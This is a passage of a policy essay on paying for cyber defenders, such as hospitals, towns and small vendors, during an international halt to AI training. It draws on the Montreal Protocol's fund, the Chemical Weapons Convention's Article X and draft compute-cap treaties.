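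The United States has part of this already. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury Department, to coordinate with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure on finding and repairing flaws. Participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse began accepting reports in July, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*. Besides coordination, a small vendor with one programmer needs somebody to write the fix.

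### Money for patches and replacements

The hospital scanner that nobody can patch has the highest harm score in the earlier comparison of hospitals and towns, 50 with or without a halt. Replacing it with one that the hospital could patch promptly (q = 0.9) would lower the score during a halt to 32. That reduction of 18 is twice the harm that the halt adds for a prompt hospital, so a fund for replacing old equipment could prevent more harm than the halt causes, even though the halt did not create the problem.

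Replacement is also the most expensive remedy. CSIS expects upgrades at water and electric utilities to be costly and to need some custom-made solutions. Neither CSIS nor Murphy and Stone give a total cost.

Repairing unsupported versions of common software would be much cheaper. About 24 million PHP services ran such versions in October, and Webglobe protected many of its old sites with fixes by one developer, Ondřej Surý. A fund could pay people like him to prepare fixes for any old version that still has many users, ideally before the flaws they repair become public. This would raise q for owners who otherwise have no fix to install. Owners might then stay on old versions indefinitely, so the fund might promise support for only a few years and help them move to supported versions in the meantime.

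Murphy and Stone propose that governments provide or subsidise security audits for small and medium-sized businesses that have no security specialists. They note that US federal money for security already goes to state and local governments, but not to private companies. The main obstacle is a shortage of specialists. If there are too few auditors, a subsidy may mostly raise their fees, so they would combine it with tuition credits and tax relief for training.

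An audit also leaves the repairs to the customer, as Equifax's did. For a company with no technical staff, the subsidy would have to pay for someone to make them.

They would also let people sue a company that loses their data after failing to meet a legal minimum of security. They admit this would affect large firms more than small ones, which may not know about the risk. The right to sue also suits data theft better than ransomware, although they expect a firm that protects its data to become safer generally.

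Their third proposal is public investment in technology that lets vendors patch their customers' systems faster. This proposal fits the staffing test best, because one vendor can use the technology for all its customers.

CSIS wants Congress to pay for security work in open-source projects, small and medium-sized businesses and local utilities, but doesn't say how much. It argues that better practices will otherwise spread slowly, because these groups lack money, urgency and expertise. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the CSIS report, and Google sells the cloud hosting that CSIS thinks can protect small firms. Murphy and Stone also favour cloud software, so CSIS is not the only source for that recommendation.

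Governments can also use their purchasing power. CSIS proposes that the US government set minimum security requirements for the software it buys and apply them to agencies and contractors six months later. A small vendor that sells the same product to a federal agency and to towns would probably improve it for both. A vendor that could not afford to meet the requirements might give up the federal contract, and the towns would not benefit.

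### Paying the companies that run the systems

Money for patching does the most good when it goes to whoever can install the patch. In October, for example, careful hosting companies installed patches for their customers. CSIS hopes that small businesses moving to the cloud will be as well protected as large corporations, but warns that some will choose not to move and that the connections of those that do may remain a weak point.

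Governments could, for example, pay hosting companies for each old website they patch within two days of a serious fix's release. Hosts that now update only supported versions would then have a reason to patch unsupported ones too. Inspectors would need access to the hosts' own records, because outside scans are often wrong about which servers have a fix.

Hospitals could get similar help through the companies that supply their patient-record systems. Hospitals hesitate to patch these systems because a faulty update can stop treatment. A supplier could test each update once on a copy of the system and then install it at every hospital it serves, so that no hospital needed its own testers. But one faulty update or one break-in at the supplier could then affect all of those hospitals at once, so suppliers would have to update a few hospitals first and wait, perhaps for a day, before updating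 the rest.

That day matters because an attacker can be faster. Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public, then use it against government customers. But the median organisation in Verizon's data takes 43 days to patch a critical flaw, so a supplier that needed two days would still close most of the gap.

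National response centres can help organisations choose which flaws to fix first. Microsoft alone released fixes for more than 600 flaws in July 2026, a record, and a small IT team cannot treat them all as urgent. In the United States, CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to use, but only after someone has confirmed an attack. Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, argues that the list needs to change because there is less and less time to wait for that confirmation.

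Response centres already issue warnings, but the weakest organisations often miss them. The centres would reach more small organisations by contacting hosting companies or software suppliers, which can act for thousands of customers. This would raise q at little cost, but only for systems that such a company runs. A water utility with pump controllers on its own premises, for example, would still need a visit.

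### How the Multilateral Fund pays

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known example of a treaty that pays for the burden it creates. It requires countries to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, many of them used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Developing countries could not easily afford the substitutes, so the treaty's Multilateral Fund pays for them. The fund has approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and 87% of the projects are complete, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the treaty's panel of technical and economic experts.

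Developed countries pay in according to an agreed scale. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set their combined contributions at $175.2 million a year from 2024 to 2026. Members set a new budget every three years, after TEAP estimates how much developing countries need to meet their next deadlines.

The fund covers "incremental costs", the extra cost of switching to a permitted chemical. A country submits a multi-year plan, and an Executive Committee of member countries checks its cost against guidelines. For each industry, the guidelines limit how much the fund will pay per kilogram of chemical that a factory stops using. If the limit is $10 and a factory gives up 50,000 kilograms a year, it can get up to $500,000. The fund does not pay for foreign owners' shares, so if foreigners own a fifth of the factory, the maximum falls to $400,000. Small and medium-sized factories can get more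 per kilogram.

Countries receive the money in instalments, and the fund also pays to verify how much of the chemicals they still use. In plans to phase out HCFCs, one family of these chemicals, the last 10% of the grant for refrigerator and air-conditioner repair comes in the final year, which gives countries a reason to finish.

The system seems to have worked. The treaty has ended about 99% of the use of controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The fund does not explain all of this decline, since the treaty also set binding deadlines and industry found workable substitutes.

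Money has recently fallen short of the experts' estimates. In November 2026, members had before them an estimated need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports. They agreed on $695 million, between 41% and 57% of it. Only $360 million of that is new money, according to allAfrica:

| Budget period | New contributions | Carried over, plus interest | Total |
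|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $525.6 million | $439.4 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

The large sums carried over suggest that slow spending is a problem, as well as donors' reluctance to give. A fund for small defenders would probably also spend slowly, because understaffed towns take a long time to write applications.

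The fund's most useful feature for a halt is that it pays for things inspectors can count. A fund for defenders could pay per unsupported machine replaced or per old software version repaired, rather than for "better security", which nobody can count. It could also follow the practice of paying small recipients at a higher rate. If aid went only to members, some governments that would otherwise let their developers train might sign to get it. This would lower N, which none of the other measures does.

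The rule on incremental costs would fit badly, though. Nobody can observe how many flaws defenders would have fixed without a halt, so nobody could calculate the added cost to a particular hospital. Even if someone could, the rule would send money to organisations that patch promptly and almost none to the town that patches late. A fund for defenders should treat the halt as an occasion to pay for reducing total harm, not just the harm the halt adds.

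An agreement would also have to help places that the Multilateral Fund leaves out. The fund pays developing countries, but many of the struggling towns and hospitals described earlier are in the United States and Britain, so rich members would have to promise to spend money at home as well.

If the fund were no larger than its model, it could pay for only limited help. The $695 million agreed in Kigali is about $232 million a year. Senator Warner's bill implies spending $2,600 a year per organisation on MS-ISAC, which mainly provides warnings and advice. At that rate, the fund would cover about 89,000 organisations worldwide.

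### What Article X promised and delivered

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and its Article X gives every member the right to request and receive assistance and protection if someone uses or threatens to use them against it. People covered by an agreement to halt AI training may likewise face attacks with tools that others have kept developing.

Each member must contribute to this help but may choose how. Under the text reproduced in Lewik's *Article X assistance and protection against chemical weapons*, it can pay into a voluntary fund, sign an agreement with the treaty's organisation to supply assistance, or declare what help it might provide if asked. Members must also report every year on their own protection programmes.

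Members have delivered little. The treaty's organisation, the OPCW, gives totals up to the end of 2025 in its *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Of 193 members, 82 had ever chosen one of the options. Only 48 had paid into the voluntary fund, which held €1.68 million, or less than €9,000 for each of the 193 members. Only Iran and Peru had signed agreements to supply assistance. In 2025, 69 members reported on their protection programmes, and 17 of those, including Peru, said they had none.

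The practical work looks better. In 2025 the organisation ran 55 training activities for more than 1,100 people, including courses in Nairobi and Dhaka that taught hospitals to sort, decontaminate and treat victims. It also trained Ukrainian specialists, made technical assistance visits and supplied equipment. A separate trust fund paid for the work in Ukraine. The Netherlands, for example, gave €500,000 in December 2024 to strengthen Ukraine's first responders (OPCW, 2024).

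Members would do more in an emergency than the voluntary fund's small balance suggests, since Article X also allows them to help one another directly. Chemical attacks are rare, so there has been little need for a large standing fund. But computer break-ins happen every day, and if every hacked hospital could request help under a similar article, requests would overwhelm a body of this size within weeks.

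Article X also provides most of its help after a threat appears, but small defenders need patches before anyone attacks them. If a halt agreement only invited countries to help in the same way, it would probably produce courses and a few donations for countries in the news. Training would help national response centres and large hospitals but would fail the staffing test for a small clinic. The Montreal Protocol did better because its members agree on a budget and each contributor's share.

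### What the draft AI agreements offer

Drafts of AI treaties have concentrated on stopping training and detecting violations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller draft from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival.

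One proposed agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 to train, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

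Defenders could keep their existing tools, because the draft preserves access to current AI. A hospital or small vendor could run a modest model on its own machines under the 16-chip limit, while a large scanning service would have to work from a monitored site. The draft would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, so drafters would need to say whether defenders may still improve the software around a model, which can greatly increase its hacking ability.

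Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of beneficial AI capabilities is among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. They suggest attracting countries with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those benefits would go to governments, so a hospital would gain only if its government passed them on. A requirement that governments do so would fit well with these incentives.

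This matters more because the proposed halt could last for decades. Weak defenders would lose more the longer they went without AI that might have patched their systems unattended, so the case for spending on q grows with every year of the halt.

The 2026 proposals described earlier, including Amodei's plan and the White House accord, mostly concern developers' own conduct. The largest promises to defenders this year, such as OpenAI's $1 billion, are separate from any agreement to slow down. Companies can therefore keep them more easily if talks fail, but no company would owe defenders anything in return for the others' restraint.

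### A review clause tied to the lag

The Multilateral Fund's three-year cycle is a useful example for reviewing aid, but AI models developed outside a halt could overtake the halted developers' models within one cycle. An agreement would therefore have to tie its reviews to the measured lag between the two. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI could run the best outside models on the same hacking tests every three months and publish how far they still trailed the halted developers' models.

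The lead should be long enough for defenders to use it. PHP's developers took 71 days to publish a fix after Calif showed the danger, and the median organisation takes another 43 days to install a critical patch, which adds up to nearly four months. Many fixes come much faster, so this is a cautious figure for difficult flaws in important software.

If outsiders start six months behind and progress at the old frontier's speed (r = 1), the lead shrinks to four months after two months of the halt. At half that speed, it would take four months to shrink that much. No government could set up a fund, hire engineers and repair much software in that time. Aid should therefore start on or before the first day of the halt, and the measurements should determine only whether to increase it.

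Members of the agreement could also use measurements to decide when to ease the halt. Compliant developers could first give trusted defenders any finished models they had kept in-house, which requires no new training. If outsiders still caught up, the members could allow limited training or end the halt. This approach follows Amodei's condition that democracies slow down by no more than their lead. It also weakens the halt, because any country that wanted the halt to end could keep training.

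Members might have less time than they expect, even if China joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that China's best company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. They think an American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would last until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. But the Emirati institute mentioned earlier says it trails by only about six months, although this is its own estimate and may not apply to hacking.

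Licensed defensive training would be the most tempting exception to a halt. Developers could apply to train existing models further for security work, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.6 Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol. This could raise s, and training agents to install updates reliably could raise q. But the same training could also make a model better at attacks, and every halted developer would have a reason to describe its next model as defensive. Licences would be safest if they covered only narrow goals, such as testing patches or staying within approved systems, and if outside testers checked that the model had not become better at hacking.

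The lag is hard to measure accurately. Memorised answers can inflate a model's score, as Irregular found with GLM-5.3. Developers who want to resume training benefit if the measured lag is short, so they should not run the tests. Ability also improves in jumps, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and tests every three months could miss a jump until attackers were already using the new model.

Non-signatories could refuse to let testers see their strongest models, and testers would never see covert ones. Members would then have to rely on indirect signs, such as unexplained attacks or flaws that no known model can find. Measures that keep patches reaching defenders depend least on this guesswork, because a fix protects a hospital no matter who trained the model that found the flaw.
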